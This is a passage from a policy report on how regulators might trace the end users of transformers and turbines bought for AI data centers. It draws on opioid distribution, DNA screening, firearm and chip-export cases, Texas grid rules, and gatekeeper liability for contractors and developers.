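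Masters had built a monitoring system after the DEA accused it of supplying rogue internet pharmacies, a case it settled in 2009 for $500,000. A computer program held any order that took a pharmacy above its highest monthly total of the previous six months, as well as orders that were unusually frequent or oddly timed. Under the written procedure, staff had to ask the pharmacy for an explanation, check it independently and get a list of everything the pharmacy had dispensed in the latest month. They also had to review notes from site visits, which might record several out-of-state license plates in the parking lot.

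Hundreds of times, staff neither reported a held order nor finished these steps. Sometimes they deleted the order or reduced it until it no longer triggered a hold. At other times they called the pharmacy and accepted whatever it told them. The DEA revoked the company's registration, and the appeals court upheld the decision in June 2017.

So good data and a written procedure are not enough if the seller would rather make the sale. Transformer makers may be less tempted during the shortage, because a manufacturer that turns away a suspicious buyer can give the factory slot to someone else, and so loses little by investigating honestly. The temptation would grow if demand fell.

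The case also depended on how much evidence a seller needs before it must report. An administrative law judge had found only one violation, because she thought Masters had to report an order only if its staff concluded that diversion was likely. DEA's acting head replied that slight or inconclusive evidence is enough for a suspicion, and the court agreed that the held orders were suspicious unless staff had dispelled the suspicion. This standard requires much less evidence than the "high probability" in export law. It might suit a rule that required transformer makers only to send reports, though they might then have to report almost every project company.

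Neither Mallinckrodt nor Masters had to identify the patients who took the pills. DEA let these checks stop at the pharmacy, which has its own registration and duties. In the data center example, the equivalent would be the cloud company, since it stands between one site and many possible users, but it has no comparable general duty.

### Synthetic DNA: each holder checks the next

Companies make DNA to order from sequences customers send them. Some sequences could help someone build a dangerous virus or toxin, and the customer may be a reseller or a scientist who will share the DNA with colleagues.

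The US health department's voluntary *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023) has separate terms for the people involved in a DNA order. The customer places the order. The principal user is the scientist who originates the order and oversees how the laboratory uses the DNA. A third-party vendor buys DNA and resells it. An end user receives DNA from one of the others and uses it.

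These terms separate the buyer from the user more clearly than most sales records do. But under HHS's definition, an end user must possess the DNA, so a similar definition for transformers would leave out the AI laboratory, as the definition in export law does.

HHS recommended that sellers confirm every customer's identity, but look into the customer's purpose only if the order contains a "sequence of concern" or is for a machine that makes DNA. The customer can then show that the work is genuine with a research plan, a grant number, a list of publications or the export form that an ultimate consignee and purchaser sign. Sellers can therefore tell from the product when to ask more, but a transformer offers no comparably clear sign.

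HHS recommended that anyone who passes on DNA with a sequence of concern check the recipient and keep a record for at least three years. It did not recommend reporting these transfers to the original seller, and considered the principal user best placed to judge the recipient. An investigator could trace the DNA through each holder's records until reaching a holder who had kept none. If power equipment sales worked the same way, the manufacturer would keep a record on Marlow, and Marlow would keep one on the utility or Site 12 LLC.

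The recommendations on DNA-making machines are more relevant to turbines. A laboratory buys a benchtop synthesizer once, uses it for years and may transfer it to someone else, so a check at the time of sale soon goes out of date. HHS recommended that manufacturers and their customers track who is using the machine throughout its life. It suggested three ways to do this:

- The machine could need chemicals that only its manufacturer sells, so that the manufacturer can check the customer at every refill.
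- Customers could report transfers to new users.
- The manufacturer could verify each new user's account before the machine will work.

A large gas turbine needs regular maintenance and special parts, which its manufacturer often supplies under a long service contract. These contracts could work a little like the refills, because the manufacturer would hear about a new owner. It would not necessarily hear about a new tenant, since the turbine needs the same parts whoever uses the electricity. A transformer needs much less from its manufacturer after installation, so the manufacturer would have fewer occasions to ask.

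In November 2026 the White House replaced part of this voluntary system with a firmer policy. Under the new rules, recipients of federal life sciences funding must buy DNA and synthesizers only from suppliers on an approved list, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* To get on the list, a supplier must verify its customers, report flagged orders, keep records for at least eight years and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA) through a service that a federal standards agency has verified. A synthesizer must block any job that such a service has not authorized, apart from limited offline use. The rules take full effect in October 2027.

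The policy covers sales through resellers. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that providers, manufacturers and third-party vendors must meet the requirements individually or jointly. A DNA company and its reseller could divide the work, with one screening the sequence and the other verifying the customer. A transformer maker and a contractor could conceivably divide their screening work too.

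The penalties fall on buyers as well as sellers. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from more for up to five years, and the violation can also count against their institution. But buyers without federal money can still use an unlisted supplier. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to pass a law covering every provider, reseller and synthesizer manufacturer that sells in the United States. Two bipartisan bills could be the basis for one.

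Large American DNA companies have endorsed legislation that would cover the whole US market. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, written before the November policy, also lists industry support for compulsory screening as one source of political momentum. Careful companies have a commercial reason to want it, since they have had to compete with rivals that skip the checks. The existence of those rivals is evidence that voluntary screening left gaps. It is too early to know how well the new system will close them. Its main means of enforcement, federal research grants, would have little effect in the data center market because most developers don't depend on them.

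### Firearms: a signed answer to the question of who is buying

A licensed American gun dealer must check the buyer's photo identification and run a background check. The buyer also fills in Form 4473, which includes a question about whether he or she is the "actual transferee/buyer." According to a warning beside the question, someone acquiring the gun on another person's behalf is not. The buyer then signs a statement acknowledging that a false answer is a felony.

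The Supreme Court's *Abramski v. United States* (2014) concerned Bruce Abramski, a former police officer who offered to buy a Glock handgun for his uncle because he thought his old police identification would get him a discount. The uncle sent him a $400 check with "Glock 19 handgun" written on it. Abramski stated on the purchase form that he was the actual buyer, passed the background check and later transferred the gun to his uncle.

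Abramski argued that federal law applied only to the person at the counter and that, in any case, his uncle could legally own a gun. The Court rejected both arguments, five to four. Justice Elena Kagan reasoned that the identity and background checks would mean little if a buyer could avoid them by sending someone else. SCOTUSblog's *Opinion analysis* quotes her as saying that "no piece of information is more important under federal law" than the identity of the person who acquires the gun. Abramski's false answer had kept the dealer from insisting that his uncle come to the shop, so it was a crime even though the uncle would have passed the background check.

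Under a similar rule for power equipment, prosecutors would only need to prove that the buyer had knowingly lied about whom the transformer was for, not that a laboratory had trained a forbidden model. But the law would have to define "buyer" carefully. The gun statute refers only to a "person" or "transferee," which the four dissenting justices took to mean the customer at the counter. Another court might read a vague transformer law the same way.

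To work for transformers, the gun rule would also have to treat an honest answer differently. If Marlow had to fill in a version of Form 4473, it would truthfully answer that it was not the actual buyer, and under the gun rule the seller would have to refuse the sale. That would stop contractors from buying equipment for their clients. A better rule would let Marlow buy but require it to name the client.

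That name would still be the utility's or Site 12 LLC's. The Court described the actual buyer as the person who is really paying for the gun and is meant to take possession of it. The AI laboratory would neither pay for the transformer nor take possession of it. Engine No. 1 could also have truthfully said it was reserving turbines for itself, since it had no tenant at the time.

The form didn't catch Abramski's false statement. The dealer suspected nothing, and federal agents found a receipt for the gun at Abramski's home while investigating him for a different crime. One case can't establish how often straw purchasers go undetected, but a seller allowed to rely on a signed answer usually won't discover that it is false. The signature mainly deters lying and makes it easier to punish.

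### AI chips: false users on paper

The chip cases are closest to an AI regulator's concerns, and they mostly describe sellers being deceived or their checks being evaded. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* summarizes three cases the Justice Department announced in 2025. By January 2026 one defendant had pleaded guilty, and most of the other claims were still allegations.

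In the largest, Operation Gatekeeper, prosecutors say a network exported or tried to export at least $160 million of AI chips to mainland China and Hong Kong from 2023 onward. It allegedly used straw purchasers and American warehouses to make the chips appear to be for customers in the United States or places such as Taiwan and Thailand. At the warehouses, people replaced the manufacturer's labels with those of an invented brand and described the goods as adapters.

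A seller in such a scheme might see an American buyer, an American delivery address and no export. BIS's advice to ask about end users even in domestic sales came in May 2025, well after the alleged smuggling began. A second case suggests that paperwork about end users isn't enough either. Prosecutors say Janford Realtor, a Florida company with no legitimate role in the chip industry, created fake contracts that named users in Malaysia and Thailand.

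The third case best shows what can expose a false user. Two people allegedly used a California company, ALX Solutions, to send chips to China through freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia. The company was formed 20 days after BIS began requiring licenses for those chips. Its export documents named the forwarders, whose business is moving goods, as the final recipients. Payments came from companies in mainland China and Hong Kong that the documents did not list as recipients. The company also failed a BIS check in Singapore on how the chips were being used.

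Most of those clues were in ordinary commercial records, so an attentive supplier or bank might have noticed some of them. Even so, prosecutors say the scheme ran from October 2022 to July 2025. The clues would be less useful for transformers, because project companies are usually new and a parent company or lender may well pay their bills. A site visit would be more useful, since a large transformer will probably still be there.

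The chip smugglers also had to move their goods to the hidden user. A developer that wanted to hide an AI laboratory could install the transformer where it had told the manufacturer it would, then let the laboratory use the computers over the internet.

### What would carry over to transformers and turbines

Spotting suspicious orders in the opioid cases depended largely on repeat sales. Masters' program could recognize an unusual order only because it had six months of earlier orders from the same pharmacy. A utility or a large contractor may buy enough transformers for a manufacturer to notice a change, but Site 12 LLC may buy one and never return. Manufacturers of large equipment do have the advantage of few customers. While Gilbert worried about manufacturers having to monitor tens of thousands of pharmacies, GE Vernova had about 100 gas turbine customers in July 2026, so its staff could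 talk to all of them about each project. Dealers in backup generators make many smaller sales, so their position is more like a drug distributor's.

Opioid reports are also easy to combine because every pharmacy has a DEA registration number. Pillard explains that DEA's investigators put together reports from all along the supply chain, which lets the agency see patterns that no single seller could. HHS encouraged DNA companies to develop a similar way to detect customers who split a dangerous sequence among several suppliers. Project companies don't have a common registration number, but reports about them could be matched by site address. If the makers of transformers, turbines and switchgear all reported deliveries to the same plot, an agency could estimate the size of the site even if each order was modest and had a different buyer of record.

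Gun dealers keep sales records by serial number so that investigators can trace a gun to its buyer after a crime. Similarly, an inspector at a suspicious data center could read the serial number on a transformer and ask the manufacturer who bought it. This should be more reliable than tracing a chip, which smugglers can relabel and carry across a border. But the manufacturer would name Marlow, and the inspector would have to continue the trace from there.

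A commercial reason for information to flow back to the seller is harder to find. Drug distributors identified pharmacies to get their refunds. Turbine makers have a reason to ask about the tenant before delivery, but little reason to care who it is ten years later. A manufacturer could offer a longer warranty or a partial refund of the deposit to buyers who kept it informed. Buyers of scarce equipment would probably accept such terms, but a competitor could attract those buyers by asking for less, as the careless DNA companies have done. The terms would work best if every manufacturer had to impose them.

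A signed statement with penalties is the easiest part to copy, if the signer knows the answer. Abramski knew whom he was buying for. Marlow may know only its client, and a developer that has reserved a factory slot may not have a tenant yet. Penalizing them for incomplete answers would be unfair and might encourage them to guess. Penalties also work better when the signer needs something the government can take away. Masters needed its DEA registration and researchers need their grants, but a project company can close after finishing one data center.

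The hardest condition to meet is a clear final user. A gun has an intended owner when the dealer sells it, and the opioid checks could stop at a pharmacy with a fixed name and address. A data center may have several tenants, each with its own customers, and all of them may change while the transformer is in service. But the transformer stays where it is, so an authority that knows the address can go back and ask again, which isn't possible with pills or DNA once someone has used them. For large power equipment, suppliers may therefore help most by reporting the address and the name of whoever controls the site on delivery. Someone else would be responsible for reporting who uses the computers after that.

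## What can a utility disclose when it is the buyer?

Suppose the utility in the invented example orders the 100 MVA transformer itself, instead of taking it over from Marlow. The laboratory still doesn't appear in the manufacturer's records, but the buyer listed there is now a company that knows much more than Marlow does. Marlow leaves once the substation is finished, whereas the utility keeps the transformer for decades and has a service contract with whoever takes the electricity. The utility can read that customer's meter and can refuse to connect a customer that won't answer its questions.

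A utility's purchases can be harder to interpret than a contractor's. Marlow buys a transformer for one job, while a utility may buy ten for its warehouse, or a turbine that will serve every home and factory on its grid. What a utility can disclose therefore depends on whether it bought the equipment with a particular customer in mind. In Richland Parish, Louisiana, the utility clearly bought equipment with one customer in mind.

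### Three gas plants for Laidley LLC

In late October 2024, the utility Entergy Louisiana asked state regulators to approve three gas plants with a combined capacity of 2,262 megawatts, a high-voltage transmission line, and new substations. It said a proposed data center made all of this necessary and named the owner as Laidley LLC, a subsidiary of Meta, according to the Louisiana Public Service Commission's *Referral of Interlocutory Ruling to Commissioners for Immediate Review*.

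Entergy proposed to build and own the plants. The turbine order may be in Entergy's name or a construction contractor's, but the turbines are for Entergy's fleet, and neither Laidley nor Meta had any reason to sign the order. A turbine maker would probably class the sale as an ordinary utility order.

The official title of the case contains neither company's name, only a reference to a "significant customer project in north Louisiana" (Kunkel 2025, *Direct Testimony and Exhibits of Catherine Kunkel*, cover page). Meta announced the data center in early December 2024, a little over a month after Entergy applied. After that, using the name Laidley did little to hide the customer's identity.

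In March 2025, two advocacy groups, the Alliance for Affordable Energy and the Union of Concerned Scientists, asked the commission to make Laidley and Meta parties to the case, which would have let the groups question both companies directly (*Peremptory Exception and Motion to Declare Laidley, LLC and Meta Platforms, LLC*, 2025). Meta did not sign the settlement that Entergy reached that August with the commission's staff, Walmart, the Sierra Club and a renewable energy association (Entergy Louisiana, *Joint Motion for Rule 57 Approval*, 2025). The commissioners approved the plants on August 20, having relied largely on the utility to explain what its customer needed.

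They had good evidence because Entergy gave them its contracts with Meta to show that the plants were necessary, The Center Square reported. The public saw less, since Kunkel had to leave out how many megawatts the data center would draw from the public version of her testimony. A turbine maker that followed the case could have learned the customer, the parish and the size of the plants, but not the size of the load.

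In October 2025, two months after the approval, Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl announced that Blue Owl's funds would own 80% of a joint venture to develop the campus. Meta kept 20% and agreed to lease the buildings, initially for four years.

| Date | What happened | What a turbine supplier could have learned |
|---|---|---|
| Before late October 2024 | Entergy planned the plants | Entergy as the plants' owner, and the customer only if Entergy named it in confidence |
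| Late October 2024 | Entergy applied for approval | That the plants were for one large customer in north Louisiana, and perhaps the name Laidley |
| Early December 2024 | Meta announced the data center | Meta as the user, from the news |
| March to August 2025 | Public filings named Laidley and Meta together | How Entergy's plants, Laidley and Meta were connected |
| October 2025 | Meta and Blue Owl announced their joint venture | A new majority owner, with Meta still the user |

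An ownership check on the campus would have identified Meta before the joint venture and mainly Blue Owl's funds afterward. A rule that used the banks' 25% threshold would have missed Meta's remaining stake. An end-use check would have identified Meta both before and after, since Meta has mostly run its data centers for its own services and is probably the compute end user here. But Meta's first lease is short compared with the life of a gas plant, so that result could also become outdated.

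The delivery addresses would have been only partly useful. S&P Global reported that Entergy planned to put two of the plants next to the data center and the third in another part of the state. An investigator would have found no data center near the third plant's turbines, although Entergy was building that plant for the same customer.

The early orders would also have been a poor guide to the site's eventual size. In April 2026, the commissioners voted 4–1 to speed up their review of seven more gas plants for Meta, totaling about 5,200 megawatts, according to Development Docket (2026), a website that summarizes local newspaper reports. If Entergy builds them all, the three original plants will account for less than a third of the gas capacity it has added for Meta.

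### What a large customer must tell the utility

Richland Parish was an easy case because Meta is famous and wanted the publicity. When a customer doesn't want publicity, what the utility knows depends on what it must ask before connecting the site.

Texas has unusually detailed requirements. By August 2026, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, had requests for 474 gigawatts of new connections, about 90% of them for data centers. In a letter to regulators ordering an audit of the projects, the state's governor wrote that this was more than five times the grid's record peak demand (Abbott, 2026). Much of this will never be built, so Texas mainly wants to know which projects are serious. The Public Utility Commission of Texas (2025) calls the rest "phantom" load.

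Texas Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, covers customers that want at least 75 megawatts, enough for very roughly 60,000 to 75,000 H100s. A customer must tell the utility if it has made a similar request elsewhere in Texas that could lead it to change or drop this one. The customer may anonymize details that competitors could use.

ERCOT (2026) requires more in its planning guide, under rules that took effect in July for Batch Zero, a one-time study of large projects. A project that is not yet running can skip part of the study if its developer meets certain conditions. The developer must show that it controls the land, through a deed, a purchase agreement or a lease of at least five years. It must post financial security for grid upgrades. If there is no better estimate, the amount defaults to $50,000 per megawatt, which is $5 million for a 100-megawatt site. The developer must also swear before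 a notary that it has ordered all equipment with a lead time of 18 months or more.

The developer must also swear that it is the "end-use customer" or has a binding contract with one, lasting at least five years, to take electric service at the site. This condition comes close to an end-use check.

But in these rules the end-use customer is whoever takes the electricity. ERCOT (2026) told regulators in August that a developer could prove it was the end-use customer with a retail electricity agreement. In the invented example, Site 12 LLC pays the electricity bill, so it could truthfully name itself without mentioning the cloud company. If the cloud company bought the electricity, the developer would have to show its contract with that company, but the laboratory would still not be named. A project can also qualify through permits and construction contracts, which doesn't require an end-use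 customer.

| What the customer must show | Proof that ERCOT can ask for | Whom it identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the site | Deed, lease or purchase agreement | The developer and the landowner |
| Financial security | Letter of credit, bank statement | The developer's bank, or its parent if the parent gives a guarantee |
| Orders for slow-to-arrive equipment | Purchase orders, delivery schedules | The manufacturer and the buyer of record |
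| An end-use customer (one route only) | Electricity agreement, or a contract with the customer | Whoever takes the electricity |
| Similar requests elsewhere | A notarized disclosure | The developer's other sites, perhaps in anonymized form |

ERCOT can therefore collect a developer's equipment orders and its contract with an electricity customer in the same file. This would let an investigator connect a transformer's buyer of record to a company closer to the computers, which the manufacturer usually can't do. The 18-month cutoff (about 78 weeks) should cover a typical power transformer, which has a lead time of 128 weeks, but not typical switchgear, at 44 weeks. The list also covers only what the developer ordered, so it would omit a transformer that the utility bought for its own substation.

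As part of his audit, Governor Abbott told regulators to find out who owns and controls each data center project and to deny a connection to any that failed to comply. ERCOT planned to survey more than 400 data centers for the audit, according to Weber (2026). The survey covers data centers as small as 25 megawatts, and ERCOT is due to report on December 10, 2026. A similar ownership check at Richland Parish would now lead first to Blue Owl.

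Abbott ordered the audit partly because some data centers had not properly answered an earlier state survey of their water and power use. The threat to withhold a connection should be more persuasive, because a project company that plans to close after one project may not care about a fine, but it can't finish the project without electricity, unless it generates its own. Someone still has to check the answers. When ERCOT reviewed 290 of the technical models that developers submit to show how their sites will behave on the grid, it could accept only about 18% at first.

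If a customer changes its equipment so much that its model is no longer valid, it must send the utility a new one. A tenant that replaced ordinary servers with an AI training cluster might well trigger this requirement. The utility would then know that the computing at the site had probably changed, but not who was doing it.

The Public Utility Commission of Texas adopted further connection standards on September 18. *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (DiGangi, 2026) reports two kinds of change from the March draft: the commission dropped a non-refundable fee and gave projects longer to meet deadlines.

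No single federal rule governs how large customers connect to the grid. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) found most grid operators' rules inadequate and told the operators to write their own, Utility Dive reported. This was less than the Trump administration had wanted, according to *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules on Data Centers* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026). In October, FERC rejected most of a plan from PJM, the largest American grid operator, to cut power to big customers that had not brought matching generation. *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026) gives as one reason that the plan intruded on the states' authority. A federal rule that made utilities ask about tenants might face the same objection unless Congress authorized it.

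PJM and other grid operators filed new proposals with FERC in November. PJM wants to study new power plants and new large customers together within a year, while others focused on flexible demand, customers' own generation and clearer costs (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). None of these aims requires a tenant's name.

Utilities' own tariffs are mostly meant to keep other customers from paying for data centers. In the Louisiana case, Glick's *Direct Testimony* (2025) for the Sierra Club examined whether Meta would cover the full added cost of serving it under Entergy's proposed rate for large customers. In July 2025, Ohio's regulators approved a data center tariff for the utility AEP Ohio. It requires new data centers above 25 megawatts to show that they are financially sound and to pay for at least 85% of the power they sign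 up for, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. These terms would work just as well if Site 12 LLC signed the contract without naming its tenant.

So a utility will usually know who contracted for the electricity, where it goes and how much power the site may draw. None of the Texas, federal or tariff requirements described here makes the utility ask who will decide what the computers do.

### When there is no single customer to name

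A transformer bought for stock has no customer when the utility orders it, so the utility can truthfully state its end use only as "for stock." Suppose a utility orders ten identical 100 MVA transformers before deciding where to put them. Three years later, it uses four to replace old units and three to serve new housing and factories, installs two at a substation for Site 12 LLC, and keeps one as a spare.

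The manufacturer might also have delivered all ten to a storage yard, in which case the delivery address would show nothing about the data center.

The utility could fix this later by reporting the serial number and location of each large transformer when it installs or moves one. This shouldn't be difficult, since a regulated utility already has to account for its equipment when it sets its rates. Simply exempting stock purchases would be a mistake, because developers are in a hurry and a utility with spare transformers is likely to attract the customers the rule is meant to cover.

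When a power plant serves many customers, it is harder for the utility to say who the turbines are for, because nobody can trace a turbine's electricity across the grid to one building. Xcel Energy, which is buying turbines ahead of data center growth across its territories, could truthfully tell a turbine maker that they were for its customers in general. Entergy could not have said that in Louisiana without contradicting its own application.

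That suggests a workable test, though no regulator appears to have adopted it for this purpose. If a utility justifies a plant to its regulator by citing a particular customer, it should be able to give the manufacturer the same explanation. If it cites general growth, it could list the large data centers it has agreed to serve, without assigning each turbine to one of them. An AI regulator could use that list to decide where to look, but the turbine order would add little information.

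Some sites have no utility to ask about their equipment. Elon Musk's AI company xAI has a permit for a plant with 41 gas turbines in Mississippi that will power its data centers directly, Power Magazine reports. Chevron's Kilby plant will also start without a grid connection. ERCOT requires large customers to disclose their own generation, including the number, size and fuel of any backup generators, and an investigator could compare these disclosures with a generator dealer's records. The requirement doesn't cover sites that never apply for a connection.

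Texas sites that combine their own power with a grid connection may be easier to trace. According to Mondaq's *Texas and ERCOT*, a site can supply itself and use the grid mainly as a backup if it qualifies as a private use network, which requires a single entity to own or control the generation, the load and the equipment that connects them. Identifying the owner of the turbines would then lead an investigator to the owner of the data center, though that owner might be leasing it to someone else.

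State ownership of a utility matters little in a domestic system, but under an international agreement it makes the utility's disclosures harder to believe. Senate Bill 6 gives city-owned utilities in Texas the same disclosures as private ones, and a city has no obvious reason to hide an AI laboratory from the state. But a national government that wanted to conceal a large AI project could tell its own utility to order the transformers and describe them as grid reinforcement. A foreign manufacturer would have no way to check the utility's statement, which would be no more reliable than the government's own.

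Even a false statement from a state utility could be useful if the project later came to light. Inspectors could read the serial numbers on the transformers and show that the state had given a false account of them, which would be much stronger evidence of concealment than a missing statement.

### Should the utility tell the manufacturer?

A utility that knows its customer may not be allowed to name it. Senate Bill 6 directed Texas regulators to stop utilities from selling or sharing what customers disclose about their duplicate requests. ERCOT's planning guide allows a utility to pass this information only to ERCOT and the state commission, so a Texas utility that gave it to a transformer maker would break the rules.

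That ban doesn't cover the rest of the file, such as the name of the end-use customer. Once the utility sends customer-specific information to ERCOT, ERCOT must protect it, but whether the utility itself may share it depends on its contract with the customer and on other state rules. A data center developer will normally ask for confidentiality in that contract. Open-records laws can make city-owned utilities release documents to the public, although those laws commonly exempt information that would help competitors.

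Texas and Louisiana have much the same arrangement, in which the authorities can see the sensitive details while the public, including equipment manufacturers, sees an edited version. An end-use statement from the utility to the manufacturer would conflict with this arrangement.

There is still a reasonable case for it. The utility has already checked the customer's land and finances, and it will serve the site long after the manufacturer has finished with the order. Regulators can also find it easily, and it has a lot to lose by lying. Its signed statement would give the manufacturer far better evidence than questioning Marlow could. The manufacturer could also notice if two utilities claimed the same transformer was for different sites, or if a drawing supposedly for a housing district looked like one for a data center.

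It would be odd, however, for the utility to give its customer's name to the manufacturer, which sells to the customer's competitors and may well be abroad. A file listing every American AI site, with its location, power supply and transformer serial numbers, would interest a foreign intelligence service. The manufacturer also couldn't do much with the name, because it has no authority to inspect the site and would have to pass the information to a government that could have asked the utility directly.

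When a large transformer fails, the utility needs a replacement at once. It should not have to wait while a manufacturer's compliance department reviews a statement about a data center's tenants, so a rule could let the utility install the unit first and report afterward.

The utility could tell the manufacturer whether the equipment is for stock, for the grid in general or mainly for one large customer, without naming the customer. If it is mainly for one customer, the utility could add the site's address and a reference number, and give the customer's name only to the authority. The manufacturer could check the statement against its drawings and the delivery address, and an investigator could use the reference number to find the customer. The utility should give the authority the name of the contracting customer and leave the compute end user blank unless it knows who that is. If a rule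 required the utility to name the end user for every site, it would probably copy whatever the developer told it, and the developer might not know either.

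## Should contractors and developers carry the duty instead?

If a utility can only repeat what a developer says about its tenant, a regulator might prefer to question the developer, or the contractor that builds the data center. Both usually know more about the finished site than a transformer maker does. But a well-informed company may still be a poor choice to carry a legal duty, because it may profit from ignoring problems, or a customer that dislikes its questions can hire someone else. Legal scholars have studied this problem since the 1980s, mostly in connection with fraud.

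### What makes a good gatekeeper

In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) uses the term for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer. Accountants are a standard example. A company will struggle to sell shares using false accounts if no accountant will approve them, so the law can reduce fraud by penalizing accountants who do.

Kraakman thought that such liability made sense under four conditions, which Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes. In plainer words, they are:

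- The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty on the wrongdoer will deter it.
- Gatekeepers don't have enough reason of their own to prevent it.
- Gatekeepers can and will prevent it reliably, even if the wrongdoer would rather deal with someone else.
- The law can get gatekeepers to detect it at a reasonable cost.

Kraakman also considered the burden on innocent people, such as honest clients who have to answer more questions. He was writing about white-collar crime, and nobody appears to have applied his conditions to the firms that build data centers. We can apply them to a hypothetical law that requires AI laboratories to declare any large site they use. The misconduct would be hiding a site.

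Threatening a well-known laboratory with direct penalties may be enough, because it has money, a reputation and executives who want to avoid prosecution. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017) argues that gatekeeper liability is worth having only if it makes deterrence more cost-effective than the alternatives, which is very hard to establish. A duty on contractors and developers would therefore add most where direct penalties are weak, for example against a laboratory based abroad or a company with few assets that its owners can close.

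Suppliers, contractors and developers have little reason of their own to stop a laboratory from hiding, because none of them loses money over what the tenant computes. Turbine makers want to know that a tenant exists, and developers want to know that it can pay. The law firm Troutman, in *Navigating Contractual Considerations in the AI Data Center Construction Boom* (2025), advises contractors to check the credit of unfamiliar clients. Huang, in the dissertation chapter *Gatekeepers as Precaution Takers*, reads Kraakman as also wanting gatekeepers to have some incentive already, since the state then spends less to make them comply. On that reading developers look best, because they already investigate their tenants' finances.

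Whether a refusal would stop a project depends on how easily the client could find a replacement. Three manufacturers dominate large gas turbines and their queues run for years, so losing a place with one of them would hurt the client. There appear to be no comparable published market shares for data center construction. Turner, DPR and Holder are among the big American builders, but regional firms do the work too, and subcontractors do much of the electrical installation. Contracting is therefore probably less concentrated than turbine making, and if a contractor turned a client away, a rival might just take the job.

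A developer's refusal could matter more while space is scarce. Troutman put the vacancy rate in existing data centers at 2.3% in 2025, so a laboratory that lost one lease might wait a long time for another. This assumes the developer is honest. If the people hiding the laboratory also own the developer, questioning the developer is no better than questioning them.

| | Supplier | Contractor | Developer |
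|---|---|---|---|
| Could a refusal stop the project? | Often for large turbines, rarely for backup generators | Probably not, since the client can hire another | Often, while space is scarce and if the developer is honest |
| Can it cheaply find out what the site is for? | Sometimes | Yes, if it designs the data center | Yes |
| Can it cheaply find out who the tenant is? | Rarely | Sometimes | Yes, once there is a lease |
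| Can it cheaply find out who decides what the computers do? | Rarely | Rarely | Only if the tenant says |

The table also shows why refusal may be the wrong duty to impose. Kraakman distinguished gatekeepers who turn people away (bouncers) from those who alert the authorities (whistleblowers) and those who supervise a client through a long relationship (chaperones). Building a data center is lawful, so a contractor that doesn't know the tenant has no basis for refusing the job, but it could still report what it is building. A developer that remains as landlord could supervise the tenant to some extent, because it deals with the tenant for years.

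Huang gives another reason to prefer a duty to report over a duty to refuse. If the authorities catch few wrongdoers but punish them harshly, gatekeepers who must refuse business may become less careful, since their own failures seldom come to light. The effect on gatekeepers who only have to report is uncertain, because harsh punishment also makes each report a stronger deterrent. Undeclared data centers could well be hard to find, which would make a duty to refuse the riskier choice.

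### What a contractor sees in the drawings

In the invented example, Marlow builds only the substation. Suppose a second contractor, Tolland, designs and builds the data center beside it. No published survey seems to cover what contractors know about their clients' computing, so what follows is inferred from what Tolland would need to do its job.

Tolland has to know how much power the site will draw, how the cooling works, and where the racks (the cabinets that hold the computers) will stand. Suppose the client wants 80 megawatts of computing in 600 racks, or about 133 kilowatts a rack. Ordinary servers draw perhaps 10 kilowatts a rack, so the same load would fill 8,000 racks. Tolland could tell that the building is for AI chips from the layout and the pipes carrying liquid coolant to each rack. The manufacturer of the 100 MVA transformer might know only that the load is large and steady.

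Tolland would also notice if someone had split a site's orders among several suppliers, because the contractor has to make all the equipment work together.

The layout doesn't show what the chips will compute, because the same racks can train a new model or answer questions from the users of an old one. The tenant's name may be missing too, particularly if the developer signs the contract and the drawings use a code name. A builder that has worked for a hyperscaler several times may recognize its standard design and make an educated guess.

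Some contractors see much less. A developer may lease out a powered shell, a building with electricity but an unfinished interior, and leave the tenant to hire its own contractor to finish it, so Tolland might never see a rack layout. Factories also build some of the power, cooling and computing sections as modules, which Troutman says crews can put together separately as parts become available. A contractor connecting a finished module needs to know how much power it draws but doesn't need to know everything inside it.

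Contractors who extend a working data center may learn more about its tenants. The operator has often promised tenants uninterrupted power and cooling, and owes them compensation for an outage. Troutman reports that owners try to pass this risk to the contractor. Before agreeing, a sensible contractor would want to know how much it might owe, and could learn something about the tenants' contracts by asking.

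### Buying the transformer or installing it

A duty that applied only to contractors who buy equipment would miss a lot of equipment, because contractors often install what the owner has bought. Troutman finds that on many data center projects the developer buys the major equipment itself, sometimes before the building has been designed. The duty would give developers another reason to buy equipment themselves, because their contractors would then not have to report.

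A duty triggered by installation would be harder to avoid, since somebody has to connect the transformer no matter who paid for it.

| How the equipment reaches the site | Would a duty on contractors that buy apply? | Would a duty on contractors that install apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Marlow buys a transformer and installs it | Yes | Yes |
| Site 12 LLC buys the transformer and Marlow installs it | No | Yes |
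| Site 12 LLC buys a used transformer from another developer | No | Yes |
| An on-site power firm brings its own mobile turbines | No | Only if connecting them counts as installation |
| The utility takes a transformer from stock and uses its own crew | No | Only if the utility counts as its own contractor |

The law could cover the last two cases by defining installation as connecting equipment above a certain size to a site's electrical system, whoever does the work. Nobody would then have to decide whether a turbine on a trailer is a permanent part of the site.

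The main drawback is that a report on installation could arrive about two and a half years after the order, because of the wait for transformers, when construction is already under way. But a later report is likely to be more complete. Whoever installs the turbines at Kilby can name Microsoft, which Engine No. 1 could not do when it made its reservation.

An installation report would still miss a later change of tenant, unless the newcomer needed more power and had to have more equipment installed.

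### When a developer knows its tenant

Roberts (2026) points out in *Can a developer turn data centers' reputation around?* that a developer few people have heard of often buys the land, arranges the power and negotiates with the county. That developer usually knows its tenant by the time construction is under way, because lenders rely on the tenant's rent when they agree to finance the building.

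Troutman explains that lenders base their loans on the long-term payments they expect from hyperscalers. In 2025, tenants had already leased 73% of the data center space that developers were building. Data Center Frontier's *Land & Expand* (2026) still lists customer commitments, power and financing among the factors shaping new deals this December.

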